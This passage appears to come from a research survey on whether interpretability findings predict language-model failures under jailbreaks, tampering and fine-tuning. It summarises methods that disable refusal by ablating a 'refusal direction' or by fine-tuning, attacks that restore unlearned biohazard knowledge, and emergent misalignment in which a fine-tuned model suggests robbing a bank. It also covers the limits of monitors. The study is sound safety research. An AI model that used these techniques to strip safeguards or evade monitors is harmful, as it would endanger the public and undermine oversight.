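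The proofs by Hadad and colleagues show that the circuit matches the model, not that either is correct. They start only from images that the model classifies correctly or, in the taxiing task, images on which it has low error. But if a small change to one of these images makes the model fail, the circuit's score must still stay within $\delta$ of the model's. Neither average faithfulness nor a percentile limit guarantees this match.

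Model size is the main obstacle. The digit model has 10,479 parameters, about one twelve-thousandth of GPT-2 small's, and each proved circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, depending on the model. Wider regions also make the circuits less informative, because the circuits grow, and one that contains nearly the whole network is bound to agree with it but explains little. As $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the average digit circuit grew from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The taxiing circuit reached 7.9 of 8 filters at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Text poses a further problem, because a reworded request isn't a small numerical change to the original.

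### What such a circuit can offer a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a developer's safety case includes a circuit for refusing harmful requests and, like the original IOI circuit, it matches nearly all of the model's refusals but few of its failures to refuse. The circuit would be good evidence about how the model refuses when it does, and the developer could use it to decide where to attach a monitor or which parts to check after an update. It would not support a claim that failures are rare or that the developer understands their cause.

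On the held-out IOI sentences, the original circuit gave the wrong name about 200 times, but only 32 of these were among the model's 225 errors. The repaired circuit gave the wrong name about 445 times and caught 169 of the errors. Both predict the model's failures far better than picking sentences at random, so even the original circuit could help to choose what to test. But a safety case depends on the failures that a test misses, and the original circuit missed 193 of the 225.

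Running the model is enough to find out whether it fails on a given sentence. A circuit can help predict some failures on inputs nobody has tried. Gao and colleagues worked out from their bracket-counting circuit that a stray open bracket earlier in the text should confuse the model. When they put one in a code comment, the model closed a simple list with two brackets. They could predict this failure because the mechanism they had identified caused it. Nobody could have predicted the "bone" error from the original IOI circuit, because it came from heads that the circuit left out.

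A failure to refuse could be of either kind. This fits Barez and colleagues' advice to treat interpretability as one of several layers of defence, not as a guarantee. Researchers can use the circuit to identify possible attacks on the refusal mechanism, but they need ordinary testing to look for anything else that might override it.

Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on errors alongside agreement on correct answers, and they regard it as a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation. The test is hardest to apply where a safety case would most need it, because a developer whose model has never been caught failing would have no errors on which to test the circuit. The measure is undefined when there are no errors, and Zhang and colleagues had to leave out two tasks because the models made only five and seven errors on the test prompts. Tasks that a model always fails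 are also a problem. *Failure by Interference* (2025) could not use its hardest bracket-matching task for GPT-2 small, because the model never succeeded and activation patching had no correct run to work from.

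## Internal perturbations compared with attacks on the input

Even if a model has never failed a safety test, its developer can disturb its activations or weights and see whether it starts to fail. This requires no explanation of how the model works, unlike a search for sentences on which a circuit's output differs from the full model's. If the results predicted how well a model withstands hostile prompts, developers could use them to estimate the risk from attacks that nobody has devised yet.

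### Eleven attacks on suppressed knowledge

Che, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), using models that had gone through machine unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, targeting biology knowledge with possible military or terrorist uses, and saved eight copies of the model during each run. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They measured the knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

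They attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the model itself: two perturbed its activations, one pruned some of its weights, one briefly fine-tuned it on unrelated text, and two fine-tuned it to try to restore the knowledge. None of the unlearning methods had trained against the prompt attacks, so these represented attacks that a developer had not foreseen. The table gives accuracy for the original model and for the best copy from four of the methods.

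| Method | How it works | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | Disturbs activations on the topic | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | Imitates a model without the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | Turns activations on the topic in unrelated directions | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% |

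Only TAR withstood tampering, and it damaged the model so much that it often struggled to write fluently.

Across the 65 models, activation perturbations, pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text tended to succeed where prompt attacks succeeded, but these correlations were generally weaker than those among the prompt attacks, which ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. Che and colleagues also predicted each model's worst result under prompt attacks from four other attack results. Including tampering attacks raised the fit from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but did not consistently improve predictions of the average result.

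Fine-tuning to restore the knowledge gave a conservative estimate of the danger, because the better of its two versions did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provided a stricter check with an attack known only to its affiliated authors. The correlations were weaker for this attack. Pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text still showed a clear correlation, but the activation perturbations, which most resemble the interventions in interpretability research, did not. Fine-tuning aimed at restoring the knowledge matched or beat the Institute's attack on 60 of the 65 models.

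A conservative estimate can still be of little use for comparing models. Prompt attacks raised accuracy by 2 percentage points after representation rerouting and by 14 after Erasure of Language Memory, while tampering raised it by 40 and 47 points, respectively. A developer with only the tampering figures would have thought the two models about equally vulnerable. If the developer plans to release the weights, though, the tampering figures measure the risk directly, because anyone can then fine-tune the model.

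Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. They used nine versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct and found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks, although nine models are too few to rule one out. Fine-tuning beat the five prompt attacks on every version except one already trained to comply with everything, but it did not usually beat a proprietary attack that runs over several turns of conversation. Fine-tuning therefore gives a conservative estimate only for prompt attacks no stronger than those five.

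### Why correlation across models doesn't show a shared mechanism

Suppose each of ten models has two unconnected safeguards, one that a perturbation can disable and another that a prompt can get around. Suppose also that longer safety training strengthens both. Perturbations and prompts will then succeed on the same models, those with less safety training, so their success rates will be highly correlated across the ten. But repairing the first safeguard in any one model would not protect it from prompts.

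Something like this probably explains part of the correlation in the unlearning experiments. Pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text, the two kinds of tampering that best predicted the Institute's attack, don't target any particular mechanism, so they plausibly measure how fragile the suppression is in general.

Che and colleagues' scoring of the attacks may also contribute, because they recorded the *increase* in accuracy, and a model that has unlearned very little has little to regain under any attack. They reduced this effect by giving more weight to models that had unlearned successfully. The 65 models also aren't independent, since most are copies saved at different stages of the same eight training runs.

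Che and colleagues find that three underlying factors explain 89% of the variation in attack success, which they take as a sign that the attacks work in related ways. They also take the weaker correlations between tampering and prompt attacks as a sign that these work differently. Correlations across models can't establish whether the attacks share a mechanism. That requires experiments on a single model to test whether a prompt changes the same internal quantity as the perturbation and whether reversing that change restores the safe behaviour.

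### The refusal direction

Refusal is a good test because researchers have studied it with both internal interventions and prompts. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed a steering vector, called the refusal direction, by contrasting a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. In 13 chat models, removing every activation's component along this direction suppressed refusal, and adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests.

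Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that removing this direction had the same effect in four models. They also measured how jailbreaks change the cosine similarity between a model's activations and this direction, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. All six kinds of jailbreak they tried lowered the similarity substantially, by as much as 83% compared with the same harmful requests in plain form. So ablation and successful jailbreaks both weaken the same internal signal, which is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than a correlation across models. It isn't proof, because jailbreaks change many other activations too, and the drop along this direction could be a side effect.

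Coalson and Hong also trained models so that refusal would not depend on a single direction. Their method finds a refusal direction, ablates it together with all those found earlier, trains the model to refuse despite the ablation, and repeats this up to ten times. In the resulting version of Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 1%. When each round of training ablated only the newest direction, ablating all ten afterward raised the rate to 97%.

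Five of the ten directions were clearly active on harmful requests. One automated jailbreak weakened all five by 10% to 15%. Two others weakened the first two directions by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. The attacks eliminated none of the five, which Coalson and Hong describe less precisely as a failure to suppress all the directions at once. The remaining activity was usually enough to block the attack, since on average only 0.5% of attacks on this model succeeded, down from 10.9% before the training.

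The variant differs from the full method in only one training step, but on Gemma 2 2B, attacks succeeded about five times as often against the variant. Making refusal harder to ablate therefore also made it harder to defeat with prompts, at least with this training method. However, the other five directions in Llama 3 8B were almost inactive on every kind of prompt, so the model may have learned some ways of refusing that a search for directions doesn't find.

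### What the ablation leaves out

A single direction can be enough to disable refusal even if it doesn't fully explain how a model refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing harmful requests, declining tasks beyond the model's abilities, and declining questions that lack necessary information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

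Steering hid these differences. Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in roughly the same proportion, so a researcher who only counted refusals would have concluded that the directions were interchangeable. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details.

When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for harmful requests, the model almost stopped refusing on safety grounds, but it still refused incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests at a rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. They had balanced their test so that the unmodified model refused half of the requests it should refuse, so a rate near 0.5 means that the ablation had hardly any effect.

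They could suppress refusal broadly with one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds, which they interpret as further evidence that refusal has several components. The result also shows that the original claim holds in a weaker form, since a single direction can disable most refusals if it is computed from varied enough examples. The choice of examples also matters for monitoring a deployed model. A monitor that tracks the direction for harmful requests could miss a change in how the model handles requests for unqualified medical advice or questions it can't answer.

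### Identically trained models

Most findings about a circuit or direction come from one set of weights. Almost all findings about the IOI circuit, for example, come from the training run that produced GPT-2 small. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much a second training run would change the results.

They used one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three models per dataset that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights and the order of the data. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They sampled 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt, and correlated these rates between pairs of models. The table gives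 the average correlations, corrected for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as pretraining on new data did. Even when a run was repeated with the same seed, the correlation between the two runs was only 0.844, because small differences in graphics card calculations build up during training. The jailbreak template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs after safety training was repeated, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run.

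A correlation of 0.811 is still high, so a jailbreak that works on one model is worth trying on another. But some of this agreement is unsurprising, because nearly all the models refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest templates. On a subset of prompts that combine known templates with known requests, Chang and colleagues subtracted the overall strength of each template and the difficulty of each request. The gap between models that share a run and models that share only the data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

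The automated judge missed many refusals, which inflated the failure rates, but human labels on four of the models also showed a gap. The largest models had only a billion parameters, and larger ones might differ less.

Chang and colleagues also compared refusal directions across 12 models from three pretraining runs on one dataset. Ablating a model's own direction raised the share of plain harmful requests it failed to refuse from 26% to 94% on average, while ablating a random direction changed that share by at most 2.5 percentage points. Arditi and colleagues' central finding therefore held in every run. But the directions from different runs were almost perpendicular, and ablating one model's direction in another had almost no effect. After a rotation aligned the two models' activations, ablating the transferred direction worked in 11 of 12 cases. A claim that refusal depends on *some*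 direction can therefore carry over to a retrained model, but a monitor that stores the direction itself would need to be refitted.

Changing the signal also changed how one model responded to jailbreak prompts. Adding two standard deviations along the refusal direction lowered its failure rate from 48% to 21%, and subtracting the same amount raised it to 74%. This provides some of the causal evidence missing from Coalson and Hong's measurements.

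To find out whether the refusal signal explains why two models break on *different* prompts, Chang and colleagues transplanted it. For each prompt, they measured how strong the signal was in model $O$, relative to that model's own average and spread, and set the signal in model $M$ to the same relative strength. If the signal explained everything, the edited model $M'$ should fail on the same prompts as $O$. They measured how far it moved towards this with

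$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M', O) - r(M, O)}{r(M, M_{\text{twin}}) - r(M, O)},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between two models' failure rates and $M_{\text{twin}}$ is a model from the same pretraining run as $M$. If $M$ and $O$ correlate at 0.82, $M$ and its twin at 0.98, and the edited model and $O$ at 0.90, closure is 0.08/0.16, or 0.5.

Closure averaged 0.492 over 12 pairs, so one number per prompt accounted for about half of the difference between two runs. The other half could involve other directions, other layers or processes that don't follow a direction. When Chang and colleagues assigned the numbers to the wrong prompts in the first three pairs, closure was −1.229, which means that $M$ became much less like $O$.

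The result depended heavily on where the signal was read. The signal came from the last token of the prompt at layer 13, which is deeper than the usual method for choosing a refusal direction considers. That method favoured a site at layer 11, and ablating the direction from there at least doubled the failure rate on plain harmful requests in 10 of the 12 models. But transplanting the signal at that site gave an average closure of only 0.029, with large differences between the three pairs tested. The experiments aren't exactly comparable, because the ablation removed the direction throughout the model and the transplant changed it from one layer onwards. Still, choosing the site by how well ablation worked would have identified a direction that controls refusal in general, but a poor place to look for why a particular jailbreak succeeds.

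### Training against internal perturbations

Latent adversarial training applies the idea of internal perturbation to defence. During training, an algorithm searches for changes to the model's activations that make it behave badly, and the model learns to behave well despite them. In general form, the training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta}(x;\, h + \delta),\; y_{\text{safe}}\big) \Big],$$

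where $h$ is the normal activation on input $x$, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\varepsilon$ is its maximum size, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output is from the safe answer $y_{\text{safe}}$. The inner step looks for the most harmful perturbation and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to resist it.

Training against internal perturbations assumes that they cover prompts nobody has foreseen. A prompt can affect the later layers only through the activations that reach them. If the model stays safe under every change to those activations up to size $\varepsilon$, it is also safe against any prompt that changes them by no more than that. But a jailbreak may change them by more than $\varepsilon$, and the search during training doesn't find every harmful change within the limit. Some of the perturbations may also produce states that no prompt can, in which case training against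 them makes the model less useful without protecting it from any attack on the input.

Latent adversarial training has worked reasonably well against jailbreak prompts. Coalson and Hong compared it with their own method and with text-only refusal training, which teaches the model to recover after the start of a harmful reply. The table shows the average success rate of six jailbreaks against each.

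| Model | Undefended | Text only | Latent adversarial training | Coalson and Hong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% | 39.6% | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 9.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Both methods that perturb activations did well on every model, and their overall averages, 2.08% and 1.64%, did not differ statistically significantly. The text-only method did almost as well on the three smaller models, so the good results there can't be due to the perturbations alone. The perturbations made a clear difference on the two larger models, where text-only training was much less reliable.

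Making the models more robust also made them comply with fewer harmless requests. Undefended models complied with about 95% of these requests on average, compared with 78% after latent adversarial training and 89% after Coalson and Hong's method. The worst result was for Llama 2, whose compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 72% to 10% after latent adversarial training.

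The benefits are smaller for unlearning. Che and colleagues found no obvious benefit from adding latent adversarial training to RMU. Prompt attacks raised the best model's accuracy by 7 percentage points with latent adversarial training and 8 without it, while tampering raised accuracy by 32 points with it and 31 without it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) added latent adversarial training to circuit breaking, another name for representation rerouting. The combination performed about as well overall as circuit breaking alone, but tended to resist some prompt attacks better.

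### Whether these defences withstand fine-tuning

A model's resistance to changes in its activations has been a poor guide to its resistance to changes in its weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. For each model and attack, it tried 40 settings and counted only those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

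All 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. One of these had undergone latent adversarial training, and another had been trained against ablation of the refusal direction. Perturbing activations had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whereas the two ordinary kinds of harmful fine-tuning produced average scores of 0.81 and 0.82 across all the models. A developer who tested such a model only with activation perturbations could therefore have judged it fairly safe to release, even though a short period of fine-tuning would undo its safeguards.

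One defended model, trained with a form of circuit breaking, did somewhat better than the undefended model after fine-tuning that was harmless in intent, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35. After malicious fine-tuning, both averaged 0.85. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but before any attack the TAR model scored only 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model.

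These failures fit the pattern that Barez and colleagues describe, in which safety training suppresses an ability without removing it. In the unlearning experiments, a single step of fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step is far too little training to teach a model that much biology, so the knowledge was evidently still in the model.

O'Brien and colleagues prevented their models from learning about hazardous biology by removing documents on it from the training data and training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the removed topic, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models showed no decline in general abilities.

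The filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt. Testing these models with fine-tuning could therefore underestimate the danger from prompts. In most of the unlearned models, fine-tuning overestimated that danger because it could restore suppressed knowledge that prompts mostly could not. The filtered models had little knowledge to restore, but a prompt could supply the missing information.

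## Mechanisms before and after fine-tuning

Most fine-tuning has ordinary purposes, such as teaching a model to chat or do arithmetic, though attackers can also use it to undo a model's safeguards. A developer who studied a mechanism in the model before fine-tuning needs to know whether it still exists and does the same job afterwards. It would also help to predict what the training will change. These are separate questions, because a mechanism can survive intact and become more important even though nothing in the original model's behaviour suggested that it would.

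### Patching between two models

Ordinary activation patching copies activations between runs of one model on two different inputs. In cross-model activation patching, the researcher instead runs the same prompt through the original model and its fine-tuned version, then copies a component's activation from the fine-tuned run into the original model. If the original model then performs as well as the fine-tuned one, the improvement passes through that component.

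Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced the method in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) to study entity tracking, a version of the entity-binding task with seven boxes. They found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that matched the full model's accuracy with all the other heads mean-ablated. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Faithfulness |
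|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added matrices | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the model's. Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%. The heads also kept their roles. Some find the right object's position and pass it on, and others use that position to fetch the object's name. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the name-fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the fine-tuned model's level. This is good evidence that training improved an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

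The faithfulness scores make the original circuit look more complete than it is. Arithmetic training raised the full model's accuracy by 16 percentage points, but the accuracy of the 72 heads alone rose by only 6 or 7. A new search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original 72. A developer who monitored only the original heads would still be watching relevant components but would miss about 100 others.

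Cross-model patching works only if both models encode the information similarly. That is plausible when one model starts from the other's weights, but refusal directions from separate pretraining runs were almost perpendicular. A failed patch is hard to interpret because it could mean either that the component doesn't matter or that its encoding has changed. The encoding can change even when the computation looks similar. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned a model to detect when someone steers it. An injected change passed through the original and fine-tuned models in a similarly regular way but ended up pointing in a different direction in each. Inserting the original model's version of the change into the fine-tuned model did not trigger detection.

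### A thin layer over old abilities

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2023) studied small transformers whose abilities could be checked exactly. In one experiment, a model learned to count how often a given letter appeared in a string, and that letter was almost always "a". The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always contained one more "b" than "a". The easy solution is to keep counting "a" and add one, which the model appears to have learned. The paper calls the added step a wrapper.

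After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the model did badly at counting "a". Pruning 5 to 15 neurons restored this ability but made the model worse at counting "b". Retraining the fine-tuned model to count "a" perfectly took about 3,000 steps, while a model that had only ever learned to count "b" needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

Jain and colleagues found something similar in small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. With the most thorough removal method, 12% of stories still had a twist, the same share as in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 44% to 56% in the fine-tuned models and 31% in the control. After 300 steps, it was 69% to 81% in the fine-tuned models and 44% in the control.

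The wrapper account does not always hold. A higher learning rate could change the underlying computation, for example when the training strings did not allow the model to get the right answer by adding one. Where the account does hold, someone who ablates the wrapper's neurons will correctly find that the new behaviour depends on them. But they may overestimate how long the behaviour will last, because a little more training can remove the wrapper and leave the old ability in use.

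A mechanism can also stay in place while the behaviour it was meant to produce disappears. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into the weights of models with up to 14 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them. The edits persisted even in runs where the steered behaviour reverted, so checking that an edit is still there isn't enough to show that it still works. Training can also weaken an intervention more directly. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a steering vector for refusal had less effect on a model trained with the vector applied.

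### The same heads in a new format

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies why models abandon correct answers when a user suggests a wrong one, for example by adding "I think the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. In three models, resetting the outputs of eight attention heads to the values they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers in held-out tests, compared with at most 8% for random sets of heads.

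Most of the base models, which have had only pretraining, already followed such hints in plain text. But four of the six could barely answer questions in chat format, so they gave few correct answers that a hint could change. Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations, none of which contained hints. The fine-tuned model followed hints in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads they had identified in a different fine-tuned version of Llama undid 54% to 73% of the errors caused by hints.

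The finding about the heads therefore carried over well from one training procedure to another. But testing the base model in chat format would have revealed few such errors and given little warning of the change.

### Similar activations, different features

Fine-tuning can change a model more than a comparison of raw activations suggests. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares the activations of the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with those of four copies, each fine-tuned on a separate task. The cosine similarity never fell below 0.96 for the raw activations, but it fell as low as 0.557 after they were encoded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. For the copy trained to refuse harmful requests, the similarity in a late layer was 0.980 before encoding and 0.707 after it.

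Part of the explanation is that a cosine similarity of 0.96 allows a sizeable change. Two activations of equal length with that similarity differ by a vector 28% as long as either one. An autoencoder feature becomes active only above a threshold, so a change of this size can switch many features on or off. When Chopra added the main directions of change to the original activations, some of the features that switched had nothing to do with the training task.

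These flips don't show that the model computes anything differently. A feature near its threshold can flip with almost no effect on later layers, and an autoencoder trained on the original model may describe the fine-tuned one poorly. Intervening on the flipped features in both models would help distinguish a change in mechanism from a change in measurement.

Reorganisation is clearer after a more drastic kind of retraining. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared models that write from left to right with versions retrained as diffusion models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. For each task, they estimated the importance of every connection in each model and kept the top 1,000. The table shows how much the two sets overlapped and how the average layer, weighted by importance,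 changed.

| Task | Overlap, Qwen pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Overlap, Llama pair | Average layer, Llama pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 19.3% | 17.5 → 20.4 | 8.8% | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Choosing a later year | 29.0% | 18.7 → 14.4 | 5.4% | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 0.8% | 16.5 → 4.8 | 3.2% | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 22.5% | 13.7 → 3.8 | 1.8% | 13.1 → 3.9 |

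Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining largely preserves the old pathways when the preceding text determines the answer, as in the first two tasks, and reorganises them when the model has to plan ahead or use later text. The change in depth supports this conclusion much better than the overlap. Even on the first two tasks, the models shared at most 29% of the connections, and the Qwen pair shared more when filling in phrases than on the IOI task. Overlap is also a poor guide to reuse, as the Pythia circuits showed. Running the old circuit in the retrained model, as Prakash and colleagues did, would test reuse more directly.

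The training method also affects how much of the original circuit survives fine-tuning. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more of it than supervised fine-tuning did, comparing each method at its best performance on the new task.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to reproduce an effect of fine-tuning by intervening on the original model. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model malicious in general. The team, at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of wrong advice in one of eight areas, such as health or car maintenance. When asked for ways to make quick money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested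 robbing a bank.

The researchers measured how often each model gave malicious answers to 44 unrelated questions. To look for a cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They selected the 1,000 features whose average activation on those questions had risen most after fine-tuning, then steered the original GPT-4o along each one. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly when steered as far as possible without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.

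The most effective feature, "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Six others relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and descriptions of what not to do. The remaining three concern fiction and first-person narration.

Steering the original model towards the toxic persona made it give malicious answers without fine-tuning. Steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their malicious answers. The other nine features also worked in both directions. Some of this success comes from selection, because the researchers chose features that worked on the same 44 questions. But the same features worked across models trained on different datasets, which selection explains less easily. The toxic persona feature also activates outside artificial states, when jailbreak prompts ask a model to play an unrestrained character. Its peak activation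 distinguishes these prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

Steering reproduced the general effect of fine-tuning but not its details. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, although the satire feature did increase those. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures.

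Wang and colleagues also tested directly whether the training data favoured the toxic persona. They steered the original GPT-4o towards that persona and measured its loss (how badly it predicted the training answers) on each dataset. The loss fell on every dataset of wrong advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the change in loss distinguished wrong from correct advice with a score of 0.82 on single examples and 0.91 when averaged over a dataset.

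This test comes closest to a prediction because it needs only the original model and the data. The researchers found the feature by studying misaligned models, so they could not have run the test before the first such model existed. A developer who has the feature could now use it to screen new data.

The feature could also give an early warning during training. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while malicious answers did not appear until 25% of the data was bad for health advice and 75% for code. Among the models fine-tuned on these synthetic datasets, the rise perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. A model trained to cheat on coding tests gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions, but its toxic persona activation was raised and it was more deceptive on other tests. But some models trained on human-written data gave malicious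 answers, often incoherent ones, with little activation of the feature, so a monitor attached to it would have missed them.

Further training also reversed most of the misalignment. After 35 steps with four examples each, a model trained on insecure code gave malicious answers 0.1% of the time if the new examples were secure code, and 0.5% if they were correct health advice. With health advice, the toxic persona's activation fell but did not return to its original level, so the model's behaviour recovered more fully than its internal state.

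### Forecasting what training will change

Researchers found the toxic persona only after training misaligned models. Other researchers try to forecast changes before training. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this without overwriting any activations. They put worked examples from the training data in the prompt and record which sparse autoencoder features change. They assume that learning from examples in a prompt resembles learning from them in training.

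They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems. Of the 100 features that training changed most, 57 were also among the 100 that the examples in the prompt changed most. The overlap was much lower for raw activation dimensions. Chance would give almost no overlap, but some features may respond to any long prompt, so examples from an unrelated subject would be a stricter baseline than chance.

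To forecast which other subjects the training will affect, the researchers measure how much worked examples from each subject change the same features:

$$\mathrm{score} = \mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_{j \in D} \big(h_j(\text{examples}, x) - h_j(x)\big)^2.$$

Here $D$ is the set of 100 features, $x$ is a question from the subject, and $h_j$ is the activation of feature $j$. The correlation between this score and the actual change in performance exceeded 0.7 in three models, so the score accounted for about half or more of the variation between subjects. But a sum of squares is never negative, so the score can predict how much performance will change but not whether it will improve.

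Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to forecast the mechanism itself. Some developers first look for the components that matter for a task and then fine-tune only those. If the original model can't do the task, the relevant mechanism doesn't exist yet, and the search may select the wrong components. The researchers therefore run a brief trial on 1% of the data, at 1% of the usual learning rate, and extrapolate from it:

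$$E_{\text{final}} \approx E(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big]\, K\Delta\theta.$$

$E$ is a component's patching effect, $\theta$ is the original weights, and $S$ is the rate at which the effect changes with the weights. $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights during the trial, and $K$ is how many times further the full training is expected to go. In practice, the researchers average the result over ten values of $K$.

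Suppose a component's effect is $\theta^2$ and the trial raises $\theta$ from 1 to 1.1. The measured effect is 1 in the original model and 1.21 after the trial. If full training moves $\theta$ ten times as far, $\theta$ will reach 2 and the effect will be 4. The formula gives 1 + ½ × (2 + 4) × 1 = 4, which is exact here because $S$ changes at a steady rate.

Fine-tuning Mistral-7B worked better when Chen and colleagues chose the parameters this way than when they used existing methods. The forecast's advantage over a simpler baseline, which measures the effects directly after the trial, grew as the tasks became harder. These results are indirect evidence about mechanisms, because the best parameters to train in isolation aren't necessarily the ones the model would use if training could change all of them. The method also assumes that training continues in roughly the direction it starts in.

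Both forecasts require the fine-tuning data. A developer can use them before its own training runs, but if it releases the model's weights, it usually won't know what data its customers will use.

### Why changing one site may not be enough

A change to the weights differs from a steering vector even within a single layer. If training changes a weight matrix from $W$ to $W + \delta W$, the layer's output on an activation $h$ changes by $\delta W h$, which depends on the input, whereas steering adds the same vector for every input.

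Training also changes many layers at once, and the effects of these changes can multiply together. Suppose a network has two layers, each of which multiplies its input by 1, and training raises both factors to 2. The output on an input $x$ goes from $x$ to $4x$. Copying the first layer's new output into the original network gives only $2x$, because the second layer still multiplies by 1. A steering vector chosen to match the trained network on $x = 1$ would add 3 to the output, but on $x = 2$ the output should rise by 6.

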